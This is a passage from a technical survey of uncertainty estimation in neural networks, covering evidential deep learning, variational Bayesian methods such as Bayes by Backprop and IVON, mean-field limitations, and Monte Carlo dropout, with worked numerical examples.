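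Sensoy and colleagues prevent this with a penalty. They reset the parameter of the true class to 1 and add the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the resulting Dirichlet from the flat one to the loss. Dir(28,1,1) becomes Dir(1,1,1) and gets no penalty. Dir(10,10,10) becomes Dir(1,10,10), whose divergence from the flat Dirichlet is 2.20 nats, so its total loss rises to 2.89. The weight on the penalty grows to its full value over the first ten passes through the training data, because a strong penalty at the start could push the network into a flat output for images it would otherwise have learned to classify.

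When an image of a handwritten 1 was rotated, an ordinary network classified it as a 2 between about 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between about 110 and 130, with high softmax confidence. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from around 50 degrees.

The penalty also discourages the network from reporting evidence on ambiguous inputs. Suppose three labels are equally likely for an input. After 27 balanced examples, the appropriate output would be Dir(10,10,10), but its full loss is 2.89 whichever label occurs. Among Dirichlets with three equal parameters, the loss is lowest when each is about 1.08, where vacuity is 0.93. A network that minimizes the loss therefore gives nearly the same output for an input that training has shown to be ambiguous as for an unfamiliar one, although the Dirichlet was meant to distinguish them.

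Yoon and Kim (2025), in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning*, observed this overlap. They trained a standard evidential network on a mixture of clear and ambiguous digits and then showed it pictures of clothing. The uncertainty scores of the ambiguous digits and of the clothing overlapped substantially, and some clear digits also got high scores. Yoon and Kim trace the problem to the Dirichlet family, which they consider too rigid, and replace it with a weighted mixture:

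Σ p_k · Dir(α + τe_k)

Here e_k is a list with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere, and the network also outputs the weights p_k and the size τ of the bonus. With α = (1,1,1), τ = 27 and weights of ½, ½ and 0, the mixture is half Dir(28,1,1) and half Dir(1,28,1). It describes an input that almost certainly belongs to one of the first two classes, though the network cannot determine which. The ordinary Dirichlet with the same mean and total is Dir(14.5,14.5,1), which describes an input with a nearly equal chance of belonging to either of those classes.

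The new model separated clear digits, ambiguous digits and clothing in the intended order. But Yoon and Kim also dropped the Kullback–Leibler penalty and constrained the network's layers, so this comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from the mixture.

### Training on examples of the unfamiliar

The Prior Networks of Malinin and Gales learn flat outputs from examples of unfamiliar inputs. For a familiar input, the training target is a sharp Dirichlet. The designer picks its total, then gives the true class a mean of 1 − (K − 1)ε and every other class a small mean ε. With three classes, a total of 30 and ε = 1/30, the target is Dir(28,1,1). For an unfamiliar input the target is Dir(1,1,1). The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the network's output from the target, with the target as the reference distribution over which the logarithm is averaged:

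L(θ) = E_in( KL( Dir(target) ‖ Dir(α) ) ) + E_out( KL( Dir(1,…,1) ‖ Dir(α) ) )

The unfamiliar inputs can come from another dataset or from a generative model that produces points at the edge of the training data.

This loss also goes wrong where classes overlap. Suppose half the labels for some kind of input are A and half are B. The target is then Dir(28,1,1) half of the time and Dir(1,28,1) the other half. The single Dirichlet with the smallest average divergence is roughly Dir(0.41, 0.41, 0.24). Its parameters are below 1, so its density is concentrated at the edges and corners. Its mutual information is 0.75 bits, about twice the 0.383 bits of the flat Dirichlet that the network learns for unfamiliar inputs, so mutual information would rank the ambiguous but familiar input as more unfamiliar. Differential entropy (entropy for continuous densities) ranks them correctly, at −2.5 nats for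 the ambiguous input and −0.7 for the flat Dirichlet.

This probably explains an odd result that Malinin and Gales got on digits with heavy noise. Using the differential entropy of a Prior Network to tell noisy digits from Omniglot characters gave an AUROC of 99.8%, far above an ordinary network and Monte Carlo dropout. Using the mutual information of the same network gave an AUROC of 22.3%, much worse than guessing. Anyone who uses a second-order distribution therefore has to choose the summary score carefully.

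In a 2019 follow-up, Malinin and Gales reversed the direction of the divergence because, according to Ulmer and colleagues, the original direction creates a target with several peaks. For the overlapping classes, the reversed loss has its minimum at Dir(14.5,14.5,1), which averages the parameters of the two targets and has a single peak between A and B.

### Limiting the total evidence

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, object to any training on unfamiliar data. They argue that in practice nobody has a sample of the unfamiliar inputs a model will meet, and that no sample could represent the infinitely many other kinds. They also note that nothing limits how much evidence a Prior Network can output for inputs unlike its training data. When they trained one on handwritten digits, with random noise as the unfamiliar data, it did not assign high uncertainty to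 empty regions of its feature space.

Their alternative derives the counts from a density. An encoder network maps the input x to a short list of features z. For each class, a normalising flow (a network that reshapes a simple distribution into a complicated one while keeping its total probability at 1) learns how the features of that class are distributed. The parameters are then

α_k = 1 + N_k · p(z | k)

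where N_k is the number of training examples in class k. If a class has 5,000 examples and its density at z is 0.002, it contributes 10 counts. Each density integrates to 1, so the evidence for class k, integrated over the whole feature space, adds up to N_k. More evidence in one region means less in another. Far from all the training features the densities approach zero, and the output returns to the flat Dirichlet. Charpentier and colleagues train the encoder and the flows together, using the cross-entropy averaged over the Dirichlet, ψ(α₀) − ψ(α_y), where α_y is the parameter of the true class. They also add a small reward for entropy, with a weight of 10⁻⁵.

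This is the most principled of the three designs, because the counts depend on where the training data lie. But the limit applies to the features, and many different inputs can have the same features. The encoder learns features that help separate the training classes, so an unfamiliar image that doesn't differ in those features can land in a dense region and receive a large count. Ulmer and colleagues discuss this failure, known as feature collapse, and report that normalising flows sometimes behave unreliably on unfamiliar data. The counts also aren't quite literal, because a density depends on the number of feature dimensions. In a later version, Charpentier and colleagues suggest setting the overall budget from that number instead of from the size of the training set.

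The spread can also come from disagreement among the members of an ensemble. Ulmer and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Malinin and co-workers that trains an ensemble first, then trains a single network to output a Dirichlet that matches the ensemble's predictions. Prediction still takes one pass, and the spread reflects differences between actual weight settings, at least on the data used for the matching. But training the ensemble takes extra computation.

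### Evidential regression

Amini and colleagues extended the approach to predicting numbers. They assume that the target y comes from a Gaussian whose mean μ and variance σ² are both unknown, and train a network to output a distribution over these two values:

μ ~ N(γ, σ²/ν)  and  σ² ~ Inverse-Gamma(α, β)

The network has four outputs for each target: γ, ν, α and β. Here α and β are single numbers, unlike the Dirichlet parameters. As in the urn, ν and α behave like numbers of observations, with ν supporting the mean and α the variance. The prediction and the two uncertainties are then

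prediction = γ

aleatoric = E(σ²) = β/(α − 1)

epistemic = Var(μ) = β/(ν(α − 1))

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, just as the variance of an average is the variance of one measurement divided by the number of measurements. With α = 6, β = 10 and ν = 10, the aleatoric variance is 2 and the epistemic variance is 0.2.

The main loss is the negative log-probability of the observed y after integrating over μ and σ². The integration gives a Student-t distribution centred at γ, with 2α degrees of freedom and a squared scale of β(1 + ν)/(να). Amini and colleagues could not reuse Sensoy and colleagues' penalty, because the divergence from a distribution with zero evidence is undefined here. They instead add λ|y − γ|(2ν + α), which penalizes evidence in proportion to the prediction error. The network is overconfident when λ = 0, and too large a λ inflates the uncertainty.

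Amini and colleagues first trained on points from a noisy cubic curve with x between −4 and 4, then predicted for x from −6 to 6. The epistemic uncertainty grew outside the training range, as intended. On nine standard regression datasets, a prediction took between 0.84 and 1.18 milliseconds, compared with about 3 to 4 milliseconds for five dropout passes or five networks, even though they ran those five in parallel.

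The formulas also show that the data alone cannot determine the split between the two uncertainties. The Student-t distribution depends on β and ν only through β(1 + ν)/ν. If α is 6, the pairs (β, ν) = (10, 10) and (5.5, 1) both give β(1 + ν)/ν = 11, so they fit any observation equally well, and both give a total variance of 2.2. But the aleatoric and epistemic parts are 2 and 0.2 for the first pair, and 1.1 and 1.1 for the second. The added penalty always favours the smaller ν, so the split depends partly on a term that Amini and colleagues introduced for another purpose, which makes it less reliable than the total variance. Ulmer and colleagues describe later repairs, including one by Meinert and Lavin that ties β to ν through a setting chosen in advance.

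### Three flowers, three methods

Ulmer and colleagues compared evidential and Bayesian predictions on the Iris dataset, which contains measurements of flowers from three species. They trained an ensemble of 50 networks, a network with Monte Carlo dropout that they ran 50 times, and a single evidential network, all with three layers of 100 hidden units. The evidential network, which they call a prior network, used the squared-error loss of Sensoy and colleagues, with a weight of 0.05 on the penalty. They examined three test points, chosen by petal length and width.

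One point lay where *versicolor* and *virginica* overlap. The evidential network's density was concentrated between those two species. Most of the ensemble and dropout predictions also fell there, though some were close to equal probabilities for all three species.

Another point lay between *setosa* and *versicolor*, close to a single unusual *virginica* flower. The ensemble and dropout predictions were split between *setosa* and *versicolor*, slightly favouring *setosa*. The evidential network favoured *versicolor* and put some density on the other species.

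The remaining point lay in an empty area about equally far from all three groups. The ensemble and dropout predictions were more spread out than before but still leaned towards *setosa* and *versicolor*. The evidential network output an almost flat Dirichlet.

Ulmer and colleagues see the advantage of the evidential approach in the empty area, where only the evidential network indicated a lack of knowledge, and it required training one model instead of 50. The example illustrates the aim of the approach well, but it is weak evidence because it covers three points on one small dataset, and at the point between *setosa* and *versicolor* the methods disagreed with no way to tell which was right. Ulmer and colleagues acknowledge that the Dirichlet shapes people hope for are idealised, and that networks do not produce them reliably without a suitable loss.

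### Evidential training as Bayesian updating

These losses began as practical choices, so it was unclear what an evidential network computes in Bayesian terms. *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) explains the computation as generalised Bayesian updating, which raises the likelihood in Bayes' rule to a power τ. With a Dirichlet prior and one observed label, this adds τ instead of 1 to the parameter for that label's class. For example, with three classes, a flat prior and τ = 27, a single label A produces Dir(28, 1, 1).

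An evidential network, in their reading, carries out an update of this kind for each input. The prior is the Dirichlet with no evidence. The evidence that the network outputs plays the role of the added counts, and the network learns both their size and how to divide them among the classes. The training loss then becomes a case of variational inference, in which the network's Dirichlet approximates the generalised posterior:

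L = E( −log p(y | π) ) + (1/τ) · KL( Dir(α) ‖ prior )

The average is over the network's Dirichlet distribution. The growing penalty weight of Sensoy and colleagues corresponds to 1/τ, so strengthening the penalty amounts to making each label count for less. Their squared error also fits this interpretation if it replaces the log-likelihood. The step that resets the true class's parameter before the penalty applies does not fit, and Liu and colleagues drop it from their version.

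This gives the evidential losses a common justification. It also shows that the resulting posterior is a distribution over the class probabilities of one input. The 27 counts in the example come from one label and a chosen τ, not from 27 observations. Liu and colleagues write that, once a delta function replaces the weight posterior, "uncertainty associated with model parameters is no longer explicitly represented". They acknowledge that their analysis agrees with published proofs that evidential uncertainty need not vanish even with unlimited data.

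Liu and colleagues conclude that vacuity measures distributional uncertainty. They support this by showing that when α₀ is large, the mutual information between the label and π is approximately (K − 1)/(2α₀) nats, which is proportional to vacuity. For three classes and α₀ = 30, the approximation gives 0.048 bits, while the exact values are 0.047 for Dir(10,10,10) and 0.041 for Dir(28,1,1). They also tested the scores on CIFAR-10 images with increasing amounts of snow, brightness change, pixelation and noise. Vacuity, mutual information and the variance of the class probabilities all rose in similar ways as the images got worse. The epistemic uncertainty of an ensemble changed differently, and they attribute this to the ensemble measuring uncertainty about the model, which their own network leaves out.

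## The case for a distribution over weights: variational inference

Almost every evidential network described so far keeps one set of weights, which amounts to assuming that training has found the right ones. Bayesians object that a finite training set rarely justifies this assumption. In the one-weight model, uncertainty about the weight accounts for 10 of the 11 units of predictive variance at x = 10, so a prediction that leaves it out is overconfident. Bayes' rule determines that contribution from the prior and the data, and nobody has to decide what the network should output for unfamiliar inputs.

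A weight posterior also describes uncertainty about the model as a whole. It gives an uncertainty at every input at once, and a label at one input can change the predictions at others, whereas an evidential network produces a separate Dirichlet for each input. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* similarly distinguishes randomness in a network's hidden units, which expresses uncertainty about a particular observation, from randomness in its weights, which expresses uncertainty about which network is appropriate.

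### Turning inference into optimisation

Variational inference searches a family of distributions that are easy to sample from for the member, q(θ), that is closest to the weight posterior. Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp applied the idea to neural networks in 1993 as a data compression problem. They looked for the network with the shortest total description, counting both its weights and its errors on the training labels. A weight that needs only a rough value takes few bits to describe. Alex Graves developed a practical version in 2011. *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, published in 2015 by Charles Blundell and colleagues at Google DeepMind, built on both with an algorithm called Bayes by Backprop. It removes a bias from Graves's gradients and works with non-Gaussian priors.

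The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior:

KL( q ‖ p(θ | D) ) = E_q( log q(θ) − log p(θ | D) )

E_q stands for the average over q. This looks useless at first, because it contains the posterior that nobody can compute. But Bayes' rule gives log p(θ | D) = log p(D | θ) + log p(θ) − log p(D), and substituting that and rearranging leads to

log p(D) = [ E_q( log p(D | θ) ) − KL( q ‖ p(θ) ) ] + KL( q ‖ p(θ | D) )

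The left-hand side is the log evidence, log p(D), which doesn't depend on q. The bracket and the last term therefore have a fixed sum, so raising the bracket lowers the divergence between q and the posterior by the same amount. Because a divergence is never negative, the bracket can't exceed log p(D), so researchers call it the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. It contains only the likelihood, the prior and q, so evaluating it doesn't require the intractable integral p(D).

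The ELBO rewards distributions whose weight settings explain the labels and charges for moving away from the prior. The one-weight model shows how the two balance. Let q be a Gaussian with mean m and variance s². Then

ELBO = −(9/2)·((m − 2)² + s²) − ½·(m² + s² − 1 − log s²) + constant

Setting the derivatives to zero gives m = 1.8 and s² = 0.1, which is the exact posterior. As s² approaches zero, the term −log s² grows without limit and the ELBO falls to minus infinity. A point estimate therefore has the lowest possible ELBO, even at the best value of the weight.

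### Bayes by Backprop, step by step

Blundell and colleagues give every weight its own Gaussian, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. To keep σ positive, they store a number ρ and set σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)).

1. Draw a random number ε from N(0, 1) for every weight.
2. Set each weight to θ = μ + σε.
3. Run the network with these weights on a batch of training examples, and compute the loss log q(θ) − log p(θ) − log p(D | θ).
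4. Use ordinary backpropagation to find the gradient of the loss with respect to θ, and convert it into gradients for μ and ρ.
5. Move μ and ρ a small step downhill.

The sampling formula in the second step, known as the reparameterisation trick, makes backpropagation possible. All the randomness is in ε, which doesn't depend on μ or σ, so a change in either has a definite effect on θ and on the loss. The loss of ordinary training with a penalty on large weights is J(θ) = −log p(θ) − log p(D | θ), and its gradient is J′(θ). For a Gaussian q, the gradient of the variational loss is J′(θ) for μ and ε·J′(θ) − 1/σ for σ. Both reuse the gradient that ordinary training already computes.

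These gradients are right on average, but any single one can be far off. Suppose that in the one-weight model μ is 1, σ is 0.5, and the draw is ε = 0.4. Then θ = 1.2, J′ = 10 × 1.2 − 18 = −6, and the gradient for σ is −6 × 0.4 − 2 = −4.4, so the step makes σ larger. But σ should shrink, because its correct value is 0.316. The average gradient over all draws is +3, which would shrink σ, but the standard deviation across draws is 10.7. This noise has been one of the main explanations for slow progress in networks with millions of weights.

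The ELBO counts the divergence from the prior only once for the whole dataset, but training usually works on small batches, so the divergence has to be divided among them. Graves gave each of M batches an equal share of 1/M. Blundell and colleagues found that giving batch i a share of 2^(M−i)/(2^M − 1) worked well. The first batch then gets about half of the divergence, and the data dominate the later batches.

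The prediction is a Monte Carlo average over S forward passes, each using a set of weights drawn from q. The spread of the S predictions is used to estimate the mutual information between the predicted label and the weights, which is zero for a single network.

The method doubles the number of parameters, and Blundell and colleagues found that each training iteration took about twice as long as one with dropout. They reduced the memory needed by deleting weights whose mean is small compared with their standard deviation. A network with 2.4 million weights misclassified 1.24% of handwritten digits, and 1.29% after they removed 95% of the weights.

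On the same task, with two layers of 1,200 units, Bayes by Backprop had an error of 1.32%, against 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for ordinary training. That result needed a prior that mixes a wide Gaussian with a very narrow one, which pulls most weights towards zero. With a plain Gaussian prior the error was 2.04%, worse than ordinary training.

Their most interesting experiment used the distribution to make decisions. An agent chose whether to eat mushrooms based on their descriptions. Eating an edible mushroom earned 5 points, while eating a poisonous one lost 35 points half the time and earned 5 otherwise. At each step, the agent drew two sets of weights from q, averaged the rewards they predicted for each action and took the action with the higher average. This is a form of Thompson sampling, which in its basic version draws one set of weights and acts as though it were correct. A network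 with fixed weights that always took the action with the highest predicted reward ate nothing for about the first 1,000 steps, so it learned nothing about eating. The agent with uncertain weights tried both actions from the start and soon made almost no mistakes. This is one task with five runs, but it shows that disagreement between weight settings has uses other than flagging odd inputs.

### What independence between weights loses

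Bayes by Backprop makes the mean-field simplification, treating all the weights as independent under q, because modeling their correlations would take too many parameters. A layer that connects 1,000 units to 1,000 others has a million weights, and a Gaussian that included every correlation among them would need about 500 billion extra numbers.

Two weights are enough to see the damage. Suppose their posterior is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. For an independent Gaussian with the right means and with variances s₁² and s₂², the divergence from this posterior is, up to a constant,

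½·(s₁² + s₂²)/(1 − 0.9²) − ½·log s₁² − ½·log s₂²

The divergence is smallest when both variances of q equal 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. This gives standard deviations of 0.44, less than half the true value of 1. The true density is a narrow diagonal ridge, and the divergence becomes very large if q puts much probability on settings off the ridge. An independent q can't tilt to follow the ridge, so the best fit is narrow enough to stay inside it.

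The mean-field approximation misstates the variance of the network's outputs. If the output at some input is θ₁ + θ₂, its true variance is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9 = 3.8, but the mean-field variance is 0.19 + 0.19 = 0.38, ten times too small. If the output at another input is θ₁ − θ₂, the true variance is 0.2 and the mean-field variance is 0.38, nearly twice too large. In this example, the approximation greatly understates the uncertainty about the sum of the weights, which the data leave poorly determined, and somewhat overstates the uncertainty about their difference, which the data determine well.

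### Missing uncertainty between clusters of data

The same pattern turns up in networks. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, studied what happens between two groups of training points. A sensible model should be confident near each group and less confident in the gap. They proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and independent Gaussian weights often cannot behave this way. Take two inputs p and q on opposite sides of the origin, on a straight line through it, and any point r on that line that is closer to the origin than both. Then

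Var( f(r) ) ≤ Var( f(p) ) + Var( f(q) )

where f is the network's output. If the variance is 0.01 at both p and q, it cannot exceed 0.02 at any such point between them. This holds for every independent Gaussian, so a better optimiser or a different prior makes no difference.

Most of the proof rests on a simple observation. Once the first-layer weights are fixed, the variance of the output is

Σ Var(wᵢ) · ReLU(aᵢ(x))² + Var(b)

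where wᵢ are the output weights, b is the output bias and aᵢ(x) is the input to unit i. Each term in the sum is zero on one side of a boundary and curves upward on the other, so the total is bowl-shaped and can't form a hump in the gap. Correlated output weights would add negative terms, which could produce one. The uncertainty in the first-layer weights needs a longer argument, but it obeys similar limits.

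To check that the approximation was at fault, Foong and colleagues trained networks with 50 hidden units on two clusters of points in two dimensions. They compared the results with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and with the exact Gaussian process for an infinitely wide network. These two references were nearly indistinguishable, and both gave much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. The mean-field network's uncertainty was as low between the clusters as at them. Monte Carlo dropout, which Foong and colleagues also treat as a variational distribution, failed in the same way.

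Deeper networks are less restricted in theory. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers, a mean-field distribution, which keeps the weights independent, can approximate any continuous mean and any continuous variance as closely as one likes, if the layers are wide enough. Their construction uses one unit in the last hidden layer for the mean and another, with a random output weight, for the standard deviation. But in their experiments, maximising the ELBO didn't find such good distributions. Mean-field networks were often ten times too confident between clusters of data and somewhat underconfident at the clusters, and extra depth didn't help. When they started training from a distribution that already had the right uncertainty between the clusters, optimising the ELBO removed it. This is strong evidence that the objective is partly responsible, though only on small regression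 problems.

They also measured the practical consequences on a ship propulsion dataset with 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. They started each model with five labelled examples and added 50 more, each time choosing the one with the highest predictive variance. Always predicting the average would give an error of about 1. With one hidden layer, the Gaussian process reached an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when examples were chosen at random. The mean-field network reached 0.94, compared with 0.15 for random selection, because choosing by variance never selected a point from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. With four hidden layers, the mean-field network's error was 0.31, compared with 0.32 for random selection.

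### Wide networks that ignore the data

Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022), in *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, found a more drastic failure. They assumed a Gaussian prior on the weights, Gaussian label noise and an odd activation function (φ(−a) = −φ(a), as with tanh). They proved that, for a fixed dataset and any depth, the predictions of the best mean-field distribution converge to those of the prior as the layers widen, so in the limit the network learns nothing from the data. The exact posterior does learn in this limit, where it becomes the Gaussian process conditioned on the data.

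The argument has two parts. For one hidden layer of M units and D inputs, the size of the average output satisfies

|E_q( f(x) )| ≤ (2/√M) · (1 + ‖x‖/√D) · KL( q ‖ prior )

So the network can only move its average prediction away from zero by moving away from the prior, and the same movement has less effect as M grows. The movement is also limited, because the prior is one of the allowed choices for q and the best q must have an ELBO at least as high. Its divergence from the prior therefore can't exceed the improvement in fit, which has an upper bound that doesn't depend on the width. If that bound is 10 nats and the factor containing x is 2, the average prediction is at most 40/√M from zero, which is 1 for 1,600 units and 0.1 for 160,000.

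Coker and colleagues call their bounds too loose to apply to networks of ordinary size, but the effect appeared at much smaller widths than the bounds require. They trained networks on two observations with labels −1 and +1. In networks wider than about 1,000 units, the average prediction stayed within about 0.01 of zero.

How far this applies in practice is less clear. The theorem requires the width to be large compared with the number of examples, and for one hidden layer the proof needs it to grow faster than the square of that number. The theorem also requires an odd activation function, which ReLU is not, and they constructed a dataset on which ReLU networks don't revert to the prior. Still, the fit got worse with width on every dataset they tried, with both odd activations and ReLU. In the digit experiments of Blundell and colleagues with a plain Gaussian prior, the error also rose,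 from 1.82% to 1.99% and 2.04%, as the layers widened from 400 to 800 and 1,200 units. But the theorem doesn't cover those networks, which used ReLU and 50,000 images, and the error under ordinary training also rose slightly with width.

### Does depth compensate?

Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020), in *Liberty or Depth*, defend the mean-field simplification. They trace the general distrust of it to David MacKay, who wrote in 1992 that a diagonal approximation "is no good" because the weights are strongly correlated. Hinton and van Camp, by contrast, guessed that training would find a version of the network in which assuming independence does little harm. Farquhar and colleagues argue that this happens in deep networks.

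Two layers of independent weights can give a linear network correlated coefficients. Let y = v(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂), with v drawn from N(0, 1) and w₁ and w₂ each from N(1, 1/9), all three independent. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ are vw₁ and vw₂. Each has variance 10/9 and their covariance is 1, so their correlation is 0.9. They are correlated because they share v, which a single layer of independent weights doesn't allow. Farquhar and colleagues proved that with three layers of independent weights, any pair of coefficients in a linear network can be correlated. They extended part of the result to networks with nonlinear units.

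They also looked at real posteriors. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to draw samples around one peak, for networks of about 1,000 weights on a simple classification task. They then fitted two Gaussians to the samples, one with all the correlations between weights and one with none. The Gaussian without correlations fit much worse in shallow networks, but the gap almost vanished as depth increased.

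Their evidence from large networks is more mixed than their summary of it. They compared versions of SWAG, a method that fits a Gaussian to the weights visited late in training, on ImageNet, a set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs. With a 152-layer network, the version that treats the weights as independent was slightly more accurate, at 80.0% against 79.1%. But its expected calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 0.057 against 0.028. That is about twice the error, a real loss for anyone who needs the uncertainty estimates, though Farquhar and colleagues describe the independent version as only marginally worse on calibration.

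Foong and colleagues reply that the two groups measure different things. Farquhar and colleagues judge an approximation by its classification scores and its fit to samples in weight space, while Foong and colleagues compare its predictions with those of the exact posterior under the same prior. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022), which sides with Farquhar and colleagues, tests the disputed case. A mean-field network with one hidden layer of 100 units showed little uncertainty between clusters, but one with three such layers showed a good deal, though less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The experiment varied the balance between the prior and the data, using temperatures from 0.1 to 100, whereas Foong and colleagues kept the standard balance. Depth can therefore restore the missing uncertainty, but perhaps only when that balance is changed, and the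 resulting distribution no longer approximates the original posterior.

### IVON and variational training at scale

Neither camp had shown that variational training could compete on large models. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, did so with an optimiser called IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton). It minimises

λ · E_q( average training loss ) + KL( q ‖ p(θ) )

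With a log-probability loss and λ equal to the number of training examples N, this objective is the negative ELBO. The distribution is still mean-field, with a mean m and a standard deviation σ for each weight, but IVON finds σ differently.

Adam, the most widely used optimiser, keeps a running number for each weight that scales the size of its steps. IVON does something similar with an estimate h of the loss's curvature, and computes σ directly from it:

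σ = 1/√( λ(h + δ) )

Here δ is the weight decay, the strength of the penalty on large weights, which serves as the prior. In the one-weight model the curvature of the average loss is 1, λ is 9 and δ is 1/9, so σ² = 1/(9 × 10/9) = 0.1, which is the exact posterior variance. The more sharply the loss depends on a weight, the smaller that weight's σ.

Estimating the curvature takes almost no extra work. IVON draws θ = m + σε, computes the ordinary gradient there and multiplies it by (θ − m)/σ². If the loss curves upward, the gradient tends to be positive to the right of m and negative to the left, so the product is positive on average and measures the curvature. A single estimate can be negative, and an extra term in the update keeps h above zero. IVON stores two numbers per weight, but Adam also keeps a scaling number for each weight during training, and Shen and colleagues found that the two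 methods had nearly identical running times.

They trained a language model with the GPT-2 architecture and 773 million weights on 49.2 billion tokens (pieces of text). Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was 12.6, against 13.0 with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Their image results are more useful here because they separate two effects. In the table below, one column gives results for a single network whose weights are the means m, and another gives results for the averaged predictions of 64 networks sampled from q. SGD, the stronger of their two baselines, is plain gradient descent with momentum.

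| | SGD | IVON, means only | IVON, 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 26 million weights: accuracy | 76.63% | 77.30% | 77.46% |
| ImageNet: calibration error | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.022 |
| CIFAR-100, 11 million weights: accuracy | 74.46% | 74.51% | 75.14% |
| CIFAR-100: calibration error | 0.113 | 0.152 | 0.021 |

On ImageNet, a single network with the mean weights achieves most of the gain in accuracy. Shen and colleagues suspect that training with noisy weights steers the network towards flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly. The improvement in calibration comes mainly from averaging the predictions of networks sampled from the distribution. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the network with the mean weights is worse calibrated than one trained with SGD, and averaging cuts the calibration error by a factor of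 seven.

On the easier CIFAR-10, IVON reached 92.71% accuracy, compared with 91.09% for Bayes by Backprop. Averaging five models took five times the training but did better, reaching 93.57% with ordinary networks and 94.37% with IVON. An earlier version of IVON won both tracks of a 2021 competition that scored methods by how closely their predictions matched those of a reference posterior, which took hundreds of specialised chips to compute. The winning entry combined several IVON models, so the result doesn't show how close a single mean-field Gaussian comes to that posterior.

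These results are consistent with the theorems. The bound of Foong and colleagues applies to any IVON network with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The result of Coker and colleagues requires far more width than data, whereas the language model was trained on about 64 tokens per weight. The IVON results show that mean-field training can work well outside those conditions. Shen and colleagues also report good uncertainty between clusters on a toy problem. IVON does not combine well with batch normalisation, a common component of image networks.

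### Newer results, and the settings they depend on

Later work has mostly adopted IVON as the standard variational method, but its benefit may come only partly from the distribution over weights. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) reports a test in which networks trained on pictures of clothing had to flag handwritten characters as unfamiliar. The AUROC was 67.4% for SGD, 79.6% for the IVON means alone and 82.0% for averaged IVON samples. The means are a single set of weights, and they account for about 12 of the 15 points gained. Mutual information cannot be computed from a single set of weights, so most of the improvement must come from the weights that variational training finds.

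*Improving Audio Question Answering with Variational Inference* (January 2026) recommends setting λ to the size of the training set, or much higher when the dataset is very small, because a small λ can make training unstable. Multiplying λ by ten with δ fixed divides every variance by ten. It amounts to counting each training example ten times, like the power τ in the Bayesian account of evidential losses. The variances from such a model therefore depend partly on the choice of λ. *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* (2026) uses this dependence deliberately in reinforcement learning. A lower λ makes the sampled networks more varied, so they try more varied answers, much as the mushroom agent did.

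Other recent work tries to avoid sampling. *Calibrated Sampling-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2026) adds a short calibration stage to networks already trained with IVON, so that prediction no longer needs repeated passes. To reduce the noise in training, *Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) replaces the average over all the weights in the ELBO with an average over the output they produce, which it computes by numerical integration. A calculation of this kind avoids drawing a single θ, which caused the noisy gradient for σ in the one-weight example.

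Tuning remains a practical obstacle, although Shen and colleagues describe good settings for IVON as often very easy to find. *Direct Message Approximation (DMA)* (2026), which proposes a competing method, tried 160 combinations of IVON's settings on a network with 83 weights and 200 training examples. The best combination fitted the training data better than the new method, with a negative log-likelihood of −0.31 against −0.16 (lower is better). But it took 500 passes through the data and extensive tuning, while the new method took 17 passes and no tuning. Fit to the training data is weak evidence of the quality of the uncertainty, so the comparison mainly shows that IVON's settings can be hard to choose on a small problem.

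## Monte Carlo dropout

Bayes by Backprop and IVON need a special training algorithm. Monte Carlo dropout can get a distribution over weights from a network already trained in the ordinary way, as long as the training used dropout, a common technique against overfitting. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that training with dropout amounts to variational inference, and that the usual way of making predictions discards the resulting uncertainty.

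### Random masks as a distribution over weights

Dropout switches off units at random during training. For each training example, the algorithm multiplies every unit's output by its own random number z, which is 0 with probability r (the dropout rate) and 1 otherwise, and it uses the same zeros when it computes the gradients. The next example gets a new pattern of zeros and ones, called a mask. Because any unit may be missing, no unit can rely too heavily on particular others. At prediction time, the usual practice is to turn dropout off and use a single set of weights, the trained weights multiplied by 1 − r, so that each unit receives about the same total input as it did on average in training.

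Gal and Ghahramani leave dropout on when the trained network makes predictions. Dropping a unit has the same effect as setting every weight that leads out of it to zero, so each dropout mask defines a complete setting of the weights. If m is the list of trained weights leading out of a unit and r is the dropout rate, the network uses m with probability 1 − r and all zeros with probability r, independently for each unit. A layer of 10 units has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible settings, and a layer of 1,000 units has about 10³⁰¹. With r = 0.1 in the 10-unit layer, the setting that keeps every unit has a probability of 0.35, and the ten settings that drop exactly one unit have a combined probability of 0.39.

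These settings and their probabilities make up the distribution q(θ). Its only parameters are the trained weights and the dropout rate. Dropping a unit sets all its outgoing weights to zero together, so those weights are perfectly correlated and q(θ) isn't a mean-field distribution. Dropout doesn't change the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input, so they remain point estimates.

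### Dropout training as variational inference

Training with dropout usually minimises

(1/N) Σ E(yₙ, ŷₙ) + λ‖M‖²

Here N is the number of examples, ŷₙ is the network's output under a random mask, E is the error, ‖M‖² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ is the weight decay. The variational objective is the evidence lower bound with its sign reversed:

−E_q( log p(D | θ) ) + KL( q ‖ p(θ) )

Gal and Ghahramani match the two expressions piece by piece.

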